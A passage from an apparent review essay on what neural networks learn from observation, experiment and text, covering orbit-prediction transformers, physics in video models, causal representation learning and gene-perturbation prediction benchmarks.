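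A model that classified every altered protein as inactive would also pass that test. The researchers therefore made the same kinds of substitution elsewhere in kinases and other enzymes, at positions with no known function. Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both classified all 58 of these proteins as active, but did so for only 3 and 8, respectively, of the 58 proteins with a change at the active site. The models were clearly using the sequence, although they may have relied on memorized information about which amino acids well-known enzymes need, and nobody measured the altered enzymes' activity.

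Gemini 4 Neon was not given the test with harmless substitutions. At least at its low-effort setting, it predicted the next amino acid no better in real proteins than in shuffled ones. Its success with the kinases may therefore depend more on written knowledge, since textbooks describe which amino acids a kinase needs.

Written records also caused some of the models' errors. Swiss-Prot, the curated section of UniProt, labels two plant proteins, RLK902 and RKL1, as inactive kinases, but a published experiment found that both could attach phosphate to themselves. All three models classified them as inactive. In other cases the models' answers differed from the database and were probably correct. UniProt places a key aspartate of the bacterial enzyme YrfG at position 9, while all three models placed it at position 16. In seven related enzymes with experimental evidence, the corresponding amino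 acid lines up with position 16.

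## Does learning from observations lead a network to the underlying laws?

Planetary orbits are a good test of whether a network can learn a law of nature from observations alone. A record of a planet's positions contains no human descriptions, and physicists know the law that governs the planet's motion. Researchers usually simulate the positions, so they also know exactly what evidence the data contain.

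### Two ways to predict an orbit

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described a planet's path as an ellipse with the sun at one focus. If r is the planet's distance from the sun and θ is its direction, then

r = a(1 − e²) / (1 + e cos(θ − θ₀))

where a is half the length of the ellipse, e measures how elongated it is, and θ₀ is the direction of the point closest to the sun. To predict an orbit this way, you fit a, e and θ₀ to all the positions so far and continue the curve. The timing comes from another of Kepler's laws, which states that the line from the sun to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times.

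Isaac Newton later explained the same paths with a force. If **r** is the planet's position relative to the sun, M is the sun's mass and G is the gravitational constant, the planet's acceleration is −GM**r**/|**r**|³. For positions recorded at short intervals Δt, this gives approximately

**r**ᵢ₊₁ ≈ 2**r**ᵢ − **r**ᵢ₋₁ − (Δt)² GM **r**ᵢ/|**r**ᵢ|³

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last adds the sun's pull. Suppose GM is 1, Δt is 0.2, and a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). A straight line would take it to (1.020, 0.199). The sun's pull reduces the first coordinate by 0.040, giving (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

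For one planet orbiting a fixed sun, the two methods predict the same path, so no number of such orbits can show which is better. They differ when, for example, a heavy second planet comes close. The path is then no longer an ellipse, but Newton's method can still predict it by adding the second planet's force.

### Accurate orbits, wrong forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a network trained on orbits learns Newton's laws. They simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each, and trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the planets' next positions. The network predicted the orbits in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999. Even 100 steps ahead, its mean squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming the planets had not moved.

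To find out whether the network had learned more than the paths, Vafa and colleagues developed the *inductive bias probe*. An inductive bias is a learner's tendency to prefer some generalisations over others that fit the data equally well. Unlike an ordinary probe, this test doesn't use the network's internal representations. It has five steps:

1. Choose a theory that assigns a state to every input. For Newtonian orbits, the state consists of the relative positions, relative velocities and masses.
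2. Generate 100 small datasets of 100 examples each. In each dataset, the answer depends only on the state, according to a different made-up rule.
3. Train a separate copy of the network further on each dataset.
4. Give every copy the same new inputs and record the answers.
5. Check whether the copies tend to give similar answers for similar states and different answers for different states.

The test measures whether the network generalises according to the state. The individual answers don't have to be correct, since several rules may fit 100 examples. For comparison, the researchers ran the same procedure on a simple model that received the true state. Unlike this model, the orbit network often gave similar answers for orbits with very different states, and different answers for orbits with similar ones.

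In a more direct test, Vafa and colleagues trained the network further on the true forces at 1% of the points in our solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. A method that looked up the two most similar true states did well with the same examples. The researchers then trained the network to predict the strength of the force in thousands of other systems, and used a program to search for a formula that matched its predictions. The correct formula is F ∝ m₁m₂/r². In five samples, the search returned five different formulas, one of which was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), and three of which didn't include distance. The search found the correct law every time when it was run on the look-up method's predictions.

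Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it had a different law for each sample. But the samples were drawn at random from one test set, so a simpler explanation is that no short formula described the network's predictions and the search returned whichever formula happened to fit each sample. Either way, the network had not learned Newton's law in a form it could reuse.

The training data gave the network little basis for learning the underlying laws. The simulation left out the pull between planets, so every path was an exact ellipse and nothing in the data favoured an explanation based on forces over one based on ellipses. A light planet's mass also has almost no effect on its path, although the force on the planet is proportional to that mass, so the positions alone aren't enough to determine the force's strength. Vafa and colleagues reduced this second problem by supplying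 two known forces from each test system. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where both masses affect the motion, and the results were just as poor.

Knowing Newton's law from text was not enough either, at least for models from 2025. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each system, without saying that the values were forces. Their predictions for the other points were mostly poor, although the models had surely trained on many explanations of the law.

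### Positions on a line and on a board

The inductive bias probe is easier to interpret when there is a fixed list of states. Let m_D(x) be the answer to input x from the copy trained on dataset D. The probe then gives two scores:

respecting state = P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that x and x′ have the same state)

distinguishing state = 1 − P(m_D(x) = m_D(x′), given that their states differ)

Vafa and colleagues rescaled both measures so that an uninformative model scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. In one task, the network followed a marker moving left and right along a line of five positions. In another, it received the list of moves in a game of Othello, and the state was the resulting board. The researchers tested transformers and several other designs, including the LSTM, an older network that updates a running memory at each step.

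| Network | Legal next moves | Respecting state | Distinguishing state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, LSTM | 100% | 0.782 | 0.921 |
| Line, transformer | 100% | 0.483 | 0.677 |
| Othello, transformer | 99.9% | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Othello, transformer not trained on games | – | 0.708 | 0.843 |

Training on Othello games made the transformer worse at distinguishing boards. It was especially likely to give the same answer for different boards that allow the same next moves, with a distinguishing score of 0.458, compared with 0.625 for boards that allow different moves. This is a natural result of training a network to predict the next move.

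The network had still learned a lot about the board. When Vafa and colleagues trained it to predict which colour had more discs, using a much larger set of examples, it was right 96% of the time, compared with 75% for a transformer that had not been trained on games. A low score on the inductive bias probe therefore means that a network doesn't readily generalise by state from a few examples, though it may still contain information about the state.

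### The same orbits with a shorter memory

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, attributed the failure on orbits to how the network was designed and trained. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate token. At the start of training, the vectors for neighbouring bins were as unrelated as those for distant ones, so the network had to learn the layout of space from scratch. It only partly succeeded. A linear probe recovered the coordinates from the trained vectors with an R² of 0.86, and the points of a circular orbit came out as four blurred clusters.

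In smaller experiments on simple waves, Liu and colleagues found that the quality of the learned layout followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D is the number of training tokens. By this formula, doubling the number of bins requires about 2.2 times as much data to get an equally good layout. The researchers avoided the problem by giving the network coordinates as ordinary numbers.

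That introduced another problem, because each predicted position becomes part of the input for the next prediction, and small errors add up. Simulated planets fell into the sun or flew off into space. Liu and colleagues therefore added random noise to the past positions during training, while keeping the true next position as the target. The network f minimised

Σᵢ ‖**r**ᵢ₊₁ − f(**r**ᵢ + σ**ε**ᵢ, …, **r**₀ + σ**ε**₀)‖²

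where each **ε** is random and σ sets the amount of noise. With a well-chosen σ, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every dataset size. Without noise, they could do worse than bins on large datasets, which may explain why Vafa and colleagues preferred bins.

The network's predictions improved, but it still didn't learn Newton's laws. Predicting the next position with those laws requires only the last two positions, so Liu and colleagues varied the *context length*, the number of past positions the network can use. They then fitted linear probes for the force and for the measurements that define the ellipse, such as its length, width and orientation.

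| What the probe predicts | R² with 2 past positions | R² with 100 past positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| Measurements of the ellipse | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Training on the same orbits produced a mostly Newtonian network when the context was short and a mostly Keplerian one when it was long. The Keplerian network predicted future positions more accurately, probably because noise in any one point has less effect on a curve fitted to many points. Someone choosing by accuracy alone would have rejected the network that better represented the force.

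In principle, both networks had enough information to use either method. The sun's mass was the same in every simulation, so the planet's current position determined its acceleration, and two exact positions were enough to work out the whole ellipse. The context length mainly affected which calculation was easier to learn. The researchers chose a length of two because they already knew the form of Newton's law, so the experiment doesn't show that a network would find the law without such help.

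An R² of 0.9 is also fairly high, so each network contained much of the information that the other represented better. And as with other probes, these results don't show that the network used the force to make its predictions. In *The Objective Decides*, Liao and Cao (2026) found a clear mismatch between what a probe could recover and what affected the predictions. They studied energy, which stays constant along an orbit. They trained networks to predict the next state of several physical systems, then replaced the part of a representation that encoded energy with its value from another state. In a pendulum network, a probe recovered energy with an R² of 1.00, but the correlation between the change in energy and the change in the prediction was −0.01. For an orbiting planet, the figures were 0.80 and −0.02.

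These networks could predict the next state without using energy, because that state follows directly from the current position and velocity. When Liao and Cao instead trained an output to predict an energy-related quantity from the same representations, the correlation rose to 0.97 for the pendulum and 0.39 for the planet.

### Sun-centred angles from Earth-based data

An earlier study had a more encouraging result. In *Discovering physical concepts with neural networks*, Iten, Metger and colleagues (2018) introduced SciNet, a network that has to pass all information about its input through a *bottleneck* of a few numbers. They simulated weekly observations of the directions of Mars and the sun as seen from Earth during Copernicus's lifetime. SciNet received both directions at a starting time and had to predict them for the following weeks.

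An encoder turned the two directions into two numbers, **h**. For each week that passed, the network added the same learned constants to them:

**h**(next week) = **h**(this week) + **b**

A decoder then converted the result back into directions as seen from Earth. The predictions were accurate to within 0.4% of a full circle. The two numbers turned out to be combinations of the angles of Earth and Mars as seen from the sun.

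Several assumptions led SciNet to the sun-centred angles. The researchers allowed it exactly two numbers, required them to change by a constant amount each week, and simulated circular orbits on which the planets move at constant speed. The sun-centred angles then change by a constant amount, but the direction of Mars seen from Earth does not, because Mars sometimes appears to move backwards. On a real, elliptical orbit, the sun-centred angle changes faster when the planet is near the sun, so a different quantity would fit the same rule better, such as the fraction of the orbit's period that has passed.

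Iten and colleagues compare this result to Copernicus' conclusion that the sun is at the centre. But SciNet's two angles don't determine which body is at the centre, because they also work in an Earth-centred model. The arrow from Earth to Mars is the sum of an arrow from Earth to the sun and another from the sun to Mars. If you draw these two arrows in the opposite order, Mars moves on a small circle whose centre travels around Earth on a larger one, as in ancient astronomy.

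*Discover physical concepts and equations with machine learning* (2024) later relaxed one of the assumptions by using a network that learns how its two internal numbers change over time, instead of having to add constants to them. On the same problem, these numbers were again combinations of the sun-centred angles, and the network learned constant rates of change for them.

The choice of simulated cases also mattered in SciNet's other tests. For a damped pendulum, Iten and colleagues gave the network's bottleneck three numbers. SciNet used one for the damping and one for the stiffness that sets the frequency, while the third stayed almost constant. Training had penalised overlap between the numbers, and the simulation varied damping and stiffness independently. If the two had always risen and fallen together, nothing in the data would have led the network to separate them.

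Observations can therefore determine what a network should predict in situations like those on record without determining how it should calculate the prediction. The bottleneck, the context length and the training task all influence which method it learns. More varied observations would rule out more methods. For example, astronomers found Neptune in 1846 because its gravity pulled Uranus off its predicted path. Vafa and colleagues' simulation left out this kind of evidence.

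### Physics in video and simulation models

Larger models show a similar dependence on the training task. *Representation Learning for Spatiotemporal Physical Systems* (2026) compares two ways of training on the same physics simulations. VideoMAE fills in missing pixels, while JEPA predicts representations of the missing parts. After further training to estimate the physical settings of three simulations, JEPA had errors of 0.079, 0.38 and 0.13, compared with 0.160, 0.67 and 0.18 for VideoMAE. Predicting pixels may work less well because they contain many details that are irrelevant to the physics.

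The training task also seems to matter more than whether the training data include captions. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports scores for linear probes that detect the direction of time in a video. V-JEPA, a video version of JEPA trained without text, scored 80.8. VideoMAE, also trained without text, scored 65.1, about the same as SigLIP (65.3), which learned from captioned images. These networks differ in other ways too, but leaving out human descriptions doesn't guarantee a good representation of motion.

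Even networks that represent motion well may not organise it as a physicist would. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, studied a newer V-JEPA and a large VideoMAE. Probes could read an object's speed from the early layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. At about the same depth, the networks began to distinguish possible events from impossible ones, such as an object vanishing. The information for identifying direction and the information for detecting impossible events lay in almost entirely separate parts of the representation, whereas a program that simulates physics would use the same variables for both tasks.

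Walrus, a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, is also hard to interpret in textbook terms. In *Sparse probes and murky physics*, Rosenfeld and Sonnewald (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to split one of its layers into 22,528 features. One feature's activity tracked the total amount of swirling in a fluid, with a correlation of 0.85. But about 10% of the features correlated with swirling more than chance would explain, and many showed a clear pattern at one moment and lost it at the next. The study examined only one layer and one kind of flow, so clearer physical concepts may exist elsewhere in the model.

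A system can succeed at a physical task with a poor model of the physics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three systems that learn to predict the results of their own actions, on simple tasks such as swinging up a pendulum. Working from images, two of them earned high rewards even though their predictions soon became inaccurate. When the researchers made one of these, TD-MPC2, plan using only its predictions, its rewards fell sharply on two of the three tasks. Other parts of the network, trained to estimate rewards and choose actions, had compensated for the errors.

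The best evidence that a video model can learn a subtle law comes from swinging lamps. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, took six existing video generators and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a shaking ceiling. The training loss contained no physical formula. A pendulum takes slightly longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one:

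T ≈ T₀(1 + θ₀²/16)

where T₀ is the period for tiny swings and θ₀ is the largest angle, in radians. Between 10° and 60°, the period grows by about 7%. Wide swings were rare in the clips, and this part of the physics accounted for only 0.74% of the swing's squared displacement. Yet after two seconds of motion as input, five of the six models reproduced the effect.

Only a model called Wan did so from a single still image, in three of four runs. Some of the others left the lamp hanging motionless at 60°. They had learned how a moving lamp swings, but didn't predict from one picture that the lamp should start to fall. *Apple-π* (2026) reports a related weakness in video models, which do worse when one physical event sets the starting conditions for another.

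Every clip in the lamp experiment also came with the pendulum's length as a number, which always matched the picture, so a model could predict the period equally well from either. When Li and colleagues supplied wrong numbers, all six models predicted the period from the picture.

*PhysWeep* (2026) cites an earlier finding that video models do well on situations like those in their training data but otherwise imitate particular training examples. Li and colleagues found this less true of models that had already trained on other videos. They trained two networks from scratch on the lamp clips, and in one test their error was about half of Wan's. Both networks also learned the effect of wide swings when given two seconds of motion. But when pendulums were longer or shorter than any in training, Wan's lamps swung as if their lengths were outside the training range in all 36 tests, while the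 new networks' lamps did so in only 14 to 18. Given a scene with three lamps, the new networks merged them into one in the centre, where the lamp had been in every training clip. All six existing models kept the lamps separate. The existing models were much larger, which may account for some of the difference, but they had also learned from videos with more than one object.

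## What can a network learn from experiments that it cannot learn from observation?

Two methods of calculating a single planet's orbit around the sun fit the records equally well and predict the same path. Causal explanations that fit the same records can make different predictions, but only about what happens when somebody intervenes.

### Two genes that usually match

Suppose an instrument records whether two genes, A and B, are active (1) or inactive (0) in each of many cells. Each gene is active in half of the cells, and the two are in the same state in 80% of them. Out of every 100 cells, both genes are active in 40, neither is in 40, only A is in 10 and only B is in 10. At least three mechanisms could produce these numbers:

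- **A causes B.** A is random, and B copies A's state with probability 0.8.
- **B causes A.** B is random, and A copies B's state with probability 0.8.
- **Something else causes both.** A and B each copy the state of a third factor with probability 0.887, so they match in 0.887² + 0.113², or 80%, of cells.

Suppose an experimenter forces one gene, A, to be active in every cell. Researchers write this as do(A = 1) to distinguish it from selecting the cells where A happens to be active.

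| Mechanism | P(B = 1 given A = 1), observed | P(B = 1) after do(A = 1) | P(A = 1) after do(B = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A causes B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| B causes A | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Something else causes both | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A network trained on the observations to predict B from A minimizes its loss by answering 0.8, whichever mechanism produced them. Observing more such cells would only make the 0.8 more precise. Extra assumptions, such as the form of the noise, can sometimes reveal the direction of cause. But *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) cites a general theorem that observations are almost always insufficient to answer every question about interventions.

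### When the causes are hidden

Networks usually receive pixels or long lists of measurements, each of which may depend on several hidden variables. *Causal representation learning* is the attempt to recover these variables and the causal links between them.

Squires, Seigal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Causal Disentanglement via Interventions*, give an example of what can go wrong. In one model, a hidden variable Z₂ influences another, so that Z₁ = −Z₂ + noise, and the instruments measure

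X₁ = −2Z₁ + 2Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − Z₂

In a rival model, Z₁ is pure noise, unrelated to Z₂, and the instruments measure

X₁ = −2Z₁ + 4Z₂ and X₂ = 2Z₁ − 3Z₂

Substituting −Z₂ + noise for Z₁ in the first pair of equations gives the second pair. The two models therefore agree on all observations, even after an experiment that changes Z₂. An experimenter has to intervene on Z₁ to tell them apart. If Z₂ and the noise have variance 1, and the experimenter replaces Z₁ with fresh noise of variance 1, the variance of X₁ falls from 20 to 8 in the first model and stays at 20 in the second.

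Squires and colleagues prove that, when all the relationships are linear, observations plus one *perfect* intervention on each hidden variable are enough to identify the variables and their links. A perfect intervention removes the influence of everything that normally causes the variable. In the worst case, failing to intervene on even one hidden variable leaves more than one possible answer.

Without the restriction to linear relationships, the requirements are stricter. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (von Kügelgen, Besserve and colleagues, 2023) proves that two different perfect interventions on each hidden variable are enough to recover the variables up to their order and scale. With two hidden variables, observations and one intervention on each are enough, except in finely tuned cases. The result doesn't require knowing which variable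 each experiment changed, but it does require knowing how many hidden variables there are. Each experiment must also change only one variable, and the measurements must depend on the variables in the same smooth, reversible way throughout. *General Identifiability and Achievability for Causal Representation Learning* (2023) also requires two interventions per variable, and provides an algorithm that succeeded on synthetic data.

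These conditions are hard to meet in real experiments. In Squires and colleagues' example of cells exposed to different small molecules, each molecule would have to disrupt one mechanism completely and leave the others alone. *What is causal about causal models and representations?* (2025) also constructs a case in which the hidden variables are identifiable but the recovered model is still not valid for predicting interventions.

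### Decisions that hold up under change

Richens and Everitt prove that an agent must have learned a causal model of its environment if it makes the best decision after every one of a large set of possible changes to that environment. If its decisions are only nearly the best, it must have learned an approximate causal model, and for small shortfalls the error in that model grows in proportion to the shortfall.

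The proof recovers the causal model from the agent's choices, roughly as in this example with the two genes. Suppose an agent has to guess whether B is active. An experimenter sets A to 1 and, in a fraction q of cells, also forces B to 0. The agent knows q but not which cells these are. If p is the probability that B is active after do(A = 1), then B is active in a fraction (1 − q)p of cells, and the agent should switch its guess from 1 to 0 when this falls below one half. If A causes B, p is 0.8 and the agent should switch once q exceeds 0.375. If A does not cause B, p is 0.5 and the agent should switch for any q above zero. An observer can therefore work out p from the value of q at which the agent switches, without looking inside the agent.

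The theorem makes several assumptions:

- The agent knows what has changed.
- It copes with changes to every relevant variable, including hidden ones, and with random mixtures of such changes.
- The changes affect which decision is best.
- The agent's own decision doesn't alter the part of the environment that determines its score. This holds for prediction, but not for steering a robot.
- The environment isn't one of the rare, finely tuned ones in which a cause has no effect on the average score.

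Richens and Everitt expected that the assumption about the agent's own decisions could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that extends the result in this way.

The theorem doesn't show that training will produce such an agent. If the training data can't distinguish between two causal models, no amount of training on that data can guarantee good decisions under both. The theorem concerns the information contained in the agent's decisions, so it doesn't imply that a probe would find a tidy causal diagram inside the network. No existing network has passed a test on every possible change, so for real networks the question is how much causal information they have learned.

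### Regulation in models of undisturbed cells

Cells are a useful example because some genes switch others on and off. scGPT and Geneformer learned from the gene activity of millions of mostly undisturbed cells. In these models, genes that are active in the same cells can have similar representations whether one regulates the other or something else controls both.

Kendiukhov (2026), in *What Topological and Geometric Structure Do Biological Foundation Models Learn?*, used an AI system to propose and run tests of 141 hypotheses, mainly about how scGPT arranges genes. Many of the tests measured whether some property of the arrangement, such as the distance between two genes, helped identify pairs in which one gene is known to regulate the other. About 40 hypotheses had results in the expected direction, and roughly 27 of those passed their main control. Fewer than 15, or about 10% of the total,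 passed the strictest test, which compared each result with the best result from several kinds of randomised data.

Co-expression, the tendency of genes to be active together, explained much of the apparent knowledge. One measure of distance improved detection of regulatory pairs by 0.017, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. When Kendiukhov compared only pairs with similar co-expression, the gain shrank to 0.008 and was no longer statistically significant in two of the three tissue datasets.

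The strongest result was a gain of 0.094 over an earlier geometric measure, and it held up in all of that test's comparisons with randomised data. It came from combining scGPT's groups of genes with a database that lists which regulators activate or repress which genes. The groups seem to reflect regulation, but the database supplied the direction and sign of each link. Under the strictest comparison, the evidence was mostly confined to immune tissue. Immune cells may have more clearly separated regulatory programs, or researchers may have documented them better.

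Kendiukhov also cites his own earlier work on attention in scGPT and Geneformer. Attention in the later layers reflected known regulatory links, but attention added nothing to simple gene-level baselines for predicting the effects of disturbing a gene.

### Predicting what happens when a gene changes

In an experiment called Perturb-seq, researchers use the gene-editing system CRISPR to switch off, weaken or boost chosen genes, then count the RNA in each cell. Each change is called a *perturbation*. Because the researchers chose which genes to change, differences in other genes' RNA are evidence that the perturbation caused them.

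Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested whether networks can predict these effects. One dataset covered 100 genes boosted singly and 124 pairs boosted together in K562, a line of leukaemia cells. The models trained on all the single genes and half of the pairs, and had to predict the other half. The simplest serious competitor just added the separate effects:

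prediction for A and B = activity with A boosted + activity with B boosted − normal activity

All the deep models, including scGPT and Geneformer, had substantially larger errors than this sum. The sum can't predict *interactions*, where two changes together do something unexpected. In a separate test, none of the models found interactions better than a baseline that predicted no change at all.

The other task was to predict the effect of changing a gene that no training experiment had changed. No deep model consistently beat either the average over all training perturbations or a linear model that gives each gene and each perturbation a short vector. *Systema*, another 2025 comparison, found that averages over perturbed cells did about as well as three established methods on ten datasets.

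Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues then kept the linear model and changed the source of its vectors, which is nearly a direct comparison of data sources. Gene vectors from scGPT, which had learned from undisturbed cells, gave better predictions than the average but not consistently better ones than vectors computed from the training experiments. Perturbation vectors from a separate large set of experiments gave the best predictions on all three datasets, including two from a different cell line than those experiments. Predictions were more accurate for genes that behaved similarly in the two lines. The tests used only four datasets from two cell lines, but they suggest that experiments contain transferable information missing from scGPT's representations.

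The way researchers train and score these models makes some of the failures hard to notice. *Learning Adaptive Perturbation-Conditioned Contexts for Robust Transcriptional Response Prediction* (Piao, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 1 to 10% of genes respond strongly to a typical perturbation. Suppose a gene rises by 2 units after 5% of perturbations and otherwise doesn't change. A network that can't tell which perturbations raise it minimises its squared error by predicting a rise of 0.1 every time. That prediction is nearly right for most perturbations but misses almost all of the rise after the few that affect the gene.

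*A systematic comparison of single-cell perturbation response prediction models* (Li, You and colleagues, 2026) found the same pull towards the average across a much larger set of 25 datasets. scGPT's predictions moved closer to the average the longer it trained on perturbation data. None of the 13 methods in the comparison reliably predicted how a perturbation would affect a new type of cell.

### Text as an input

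Written descriptions of genes are surprisingly useful for predicting how gene activity changes in an experiment. *Harmonised benchmarking of foundation models for single-cell and spatial transcriptomics* (Chen, Zahedi and colleagues, 2026) compared four models on three K562 datasets. All four reproduced overall gene activity almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.98 to 0.99, mainly because most genes hardly change. The correlation between predicted and measured changes in the genes that respond most is a more useful score. Embeddings made from text scored highest on two datasets, with GenePT at 0.74 on one and a similar method, scELMo, at 0.75 on the other. Every model did worse on the third, a genome-wide screen, where CellPLM, which learned from gene activity, scored 0.460 and narrowly beat scELMo at 0.458.

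A gene's summary may include what happened when earlier researchers disabled the gene, so text could supply causal information that data from undisturbed cells lack. The comparison doesn't prove this, because Chen and colleagues fed the text embeddings into the prediction stage of GEARS, a model designed for perturbations, while the other models used their own prediction methods. They also compared the four models only with one another, not with the simple baselines.

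Piao and colleagues use text more selectively. Their model combines a description of the perturbed gene with a database of known links between genes, and picks out a small set of genes that are likely to matter. It also penalises predicted changes in genes that didn't respond in training. In one example, the correlation for the 114 responding genes was 0.689, up from 0.617 with an earlier model. The model did better than its competitors in four cell lines, but its gains come from several changes at once, so they don't measure the value of text alone.

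### Pretraining on perturbed cells

Training on many experiments should help if experiments contain what observation lacks. In *CytoWave*, Miao, Yan and colleagues (2026) collected 24.7 million human and mouse cells from 42 perturbation datasets and set five of the datasets aside for testing. Their model first learned to fill in hidden values in *control* cells, in which nobody had changed a gene. It then learned to predict perturbed cells from control cells and the name of the changed gene. Finally, they trained it on part of each test dataset.

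The next table compares the full model with a version not pretrained on perturbed cells and with CPA, an older model. The correlations are between predicted and measured changes in single cells, and single-cell measurements are noisy.

| Test dataset | Correlation, CPA | Correlation, control cells only | Correlation, full model | Error, control cells only | Error, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
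| Datlinger 2017 | 0.132 | 0.187 | 0.189 | 1.082 | 1.077 |
| Datlinger 2017, stimulated cells | 0.237 | 0.278 | 0.279 | 0.891 | 0.867 |
| Papalexi 2021 | 0.251 | 0.252 | 0.255 | 0.852 | 0.791 |
| Gasperini 2019 | 0.102 | 0.108 | 0.112 | 1.298 | 1.133 |
| Santinha 2023 | 0.101 | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.871 | 0.833 |

Pretraining on perturbed cells reduced the average error by up to 13% but barely changed the correlations. Miao and colleagues conclude that this pretraining consistently improves performance, but most of the differences in correlation are smaller than the variation between training runs. Both versions of the model later trained on perturbations from the test dataset, so the results don't show that experiments are unnecessary. The control cells also came from perturbation studies, so they probably resembled the test cells more closely than cells from a general atlas would.

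GenePert, which predicts the effects of perturbations from GenePT's text embeddings, had correlations near zero in the same tests. This seems to contradict Chen and colleagues' result, but GenePert predicts the average response of a population of cells, and Miao and colleagues note that scoring single cells may understate how well such methods perform. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* considers the wider dispute unsettled, since several newer benchmarks have found measures on which large pretrained models do better than simple ones.

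### What the experiments leave out

Experiments test only a small fraction of the possible changes. The 100 genes in the K562 dataset could form 4,950 pairs, of which the experimenters tested 124. The roughly 19,000 human protein-coding genes could form over 180 million pairs. Li and colleagues note that current methods work best in cell lines, which grow easily in the laboratory, and are hard to apply to cells taken directly from a patient or still inside an animal. A network trained on cell-line experiments may learn causal relationships that hold in K562 cells but not in a healthy liver.

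The interventions also fall short of what the theorems require. Weakening a gene doesn't set its activity to a chosen value, and sometimes the attempt fails to weaken it. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues did not remove perturbations that had no effect on their target gene. Cells processed on different days or in different laboratories also differ for technical reasons, and biologists call these differences *batch effects*. If one batch contains all the perturbed cells and another all the controls, a network can learn a difference in handling as if it were an effect of the gene. Miao and colleagues therefore paired each perturbed cell with a control from the same experiment.

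### Measured mutations

Proteins are easier to experiment on systematically, because a laboratory can make thousands of variants of one protein and measure them all. These measurements help to separate fitness from ancestry, which natural sequences alone can't do. If an experimenter makes one version of a protein with a common amino acid and another with a rare one, and both are equally active, that is direct evidence that the common one is no better for that activity. Ancestry can't explain the result, because the experimenter chose the sequences.

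Researchers often take a network trained on natural sequences and train it further on the measurements. The network already has broad knowledge of proteins from the natural sequences, so it needs fewer experiments to learn which differences matter. Larger ProGen3 models gained more from this kind of training than smaller ones did. BioEmu was similarly trained on stability measurements, but after first being trained on predicted structures and simulations.

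A network trained on measurements learns about whatever the laboratory measured. The brightness of green fluorescent protein in bacteria doesn't show whether a variant would help a jellyfish, and a variant that folds well may have lost its function. Natural protein sequences were shaped by selection under natural conditions, so they and laboratory measurements each provide information that the other lacks.

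### Experiments in writing

Text falls between observation and experiment. A language model doesn't intervene on anything while learning to predict the next word, but the text may describe other people's interventions. "We switched off gene A, and gene B stopped being expressed" is very different evidence from "A and B are often active together". Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) point out in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that experimental data in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads the paper.

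The computer scientist Judea Pearl has argued that systems trained only to fit observed data can learn associations but can't reason about actions or experiments. In response, Lampinen and colleagues tested whether a network could learn how to experiment purely by imitation. In each round, five variables had a new set of causal links. An expert program set each variable in turn, observed the others, and then chose the best intervention for raising a particular target. The network trained on records of the expert's choices and never acted during training.

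In the training rounds, variable D never affected variable E, even indirectly. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E, and the network had to run its own experiments because watching the variables was not enough. It discovered the new link and earned close to the highest possible reward. Its choices were closer to the expert's than to those of simple rules, such as repeating whichever action had produced the highest value, or to choices based on correlations.

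Written explanations helped in harder tasks. In one, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture, so the rewards didn't show which property mattered. The networks were later tested on sets where a different object was unique in each property. Those that had also learned to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unique texture.

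The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only to predict text. They gave it four written examples of experiments in which the property that mattered was always one of the same two, such as colour or shape. Chinchilla could work out from new experiments that the third property mattered, but only when the examples included explanations and reasoning.

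These worlds were small, with a handful of variables and few possible actions, and the expert's demonstrations in the imitation experiments were nearly perfect. Published experiments are messier, and people are more likely to write up those that worked. Lampinen and colleagues also expect learners that can act during training to generally develop more robust strategies. Still, their results show that a network can learn from written or recorded experiments how to find causes absent from its training data, as long as it can then run its own experiments.

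## Do networks trained on different sources arrive at the same concepts?

Every data source leaves something out, but photographs, sentences and measurements can still record the same things. Some researchers therefore expect large enough networks to represent the world in the same way, whatever data they train on.

### The case for convergence

In the best-known version of this idea, *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argue that networks trained on different data and for different tasks are approaching one statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, pictures and text are the shadows, and large networks supposedly recover more and more of the reality behind them.

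Huh and colleagues compared 78 image networks, grouped by how well they did on standard visual tasks. The most capable networks had similar representations, while the weaker ones varied more. They then compared image networks with language models, using pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its arrangement of the captions resembled the image networks' arrangement of the pictures. CLIP networks, which learn from captions, were the most similar to language models, but became less similar after further training to classify pictures.

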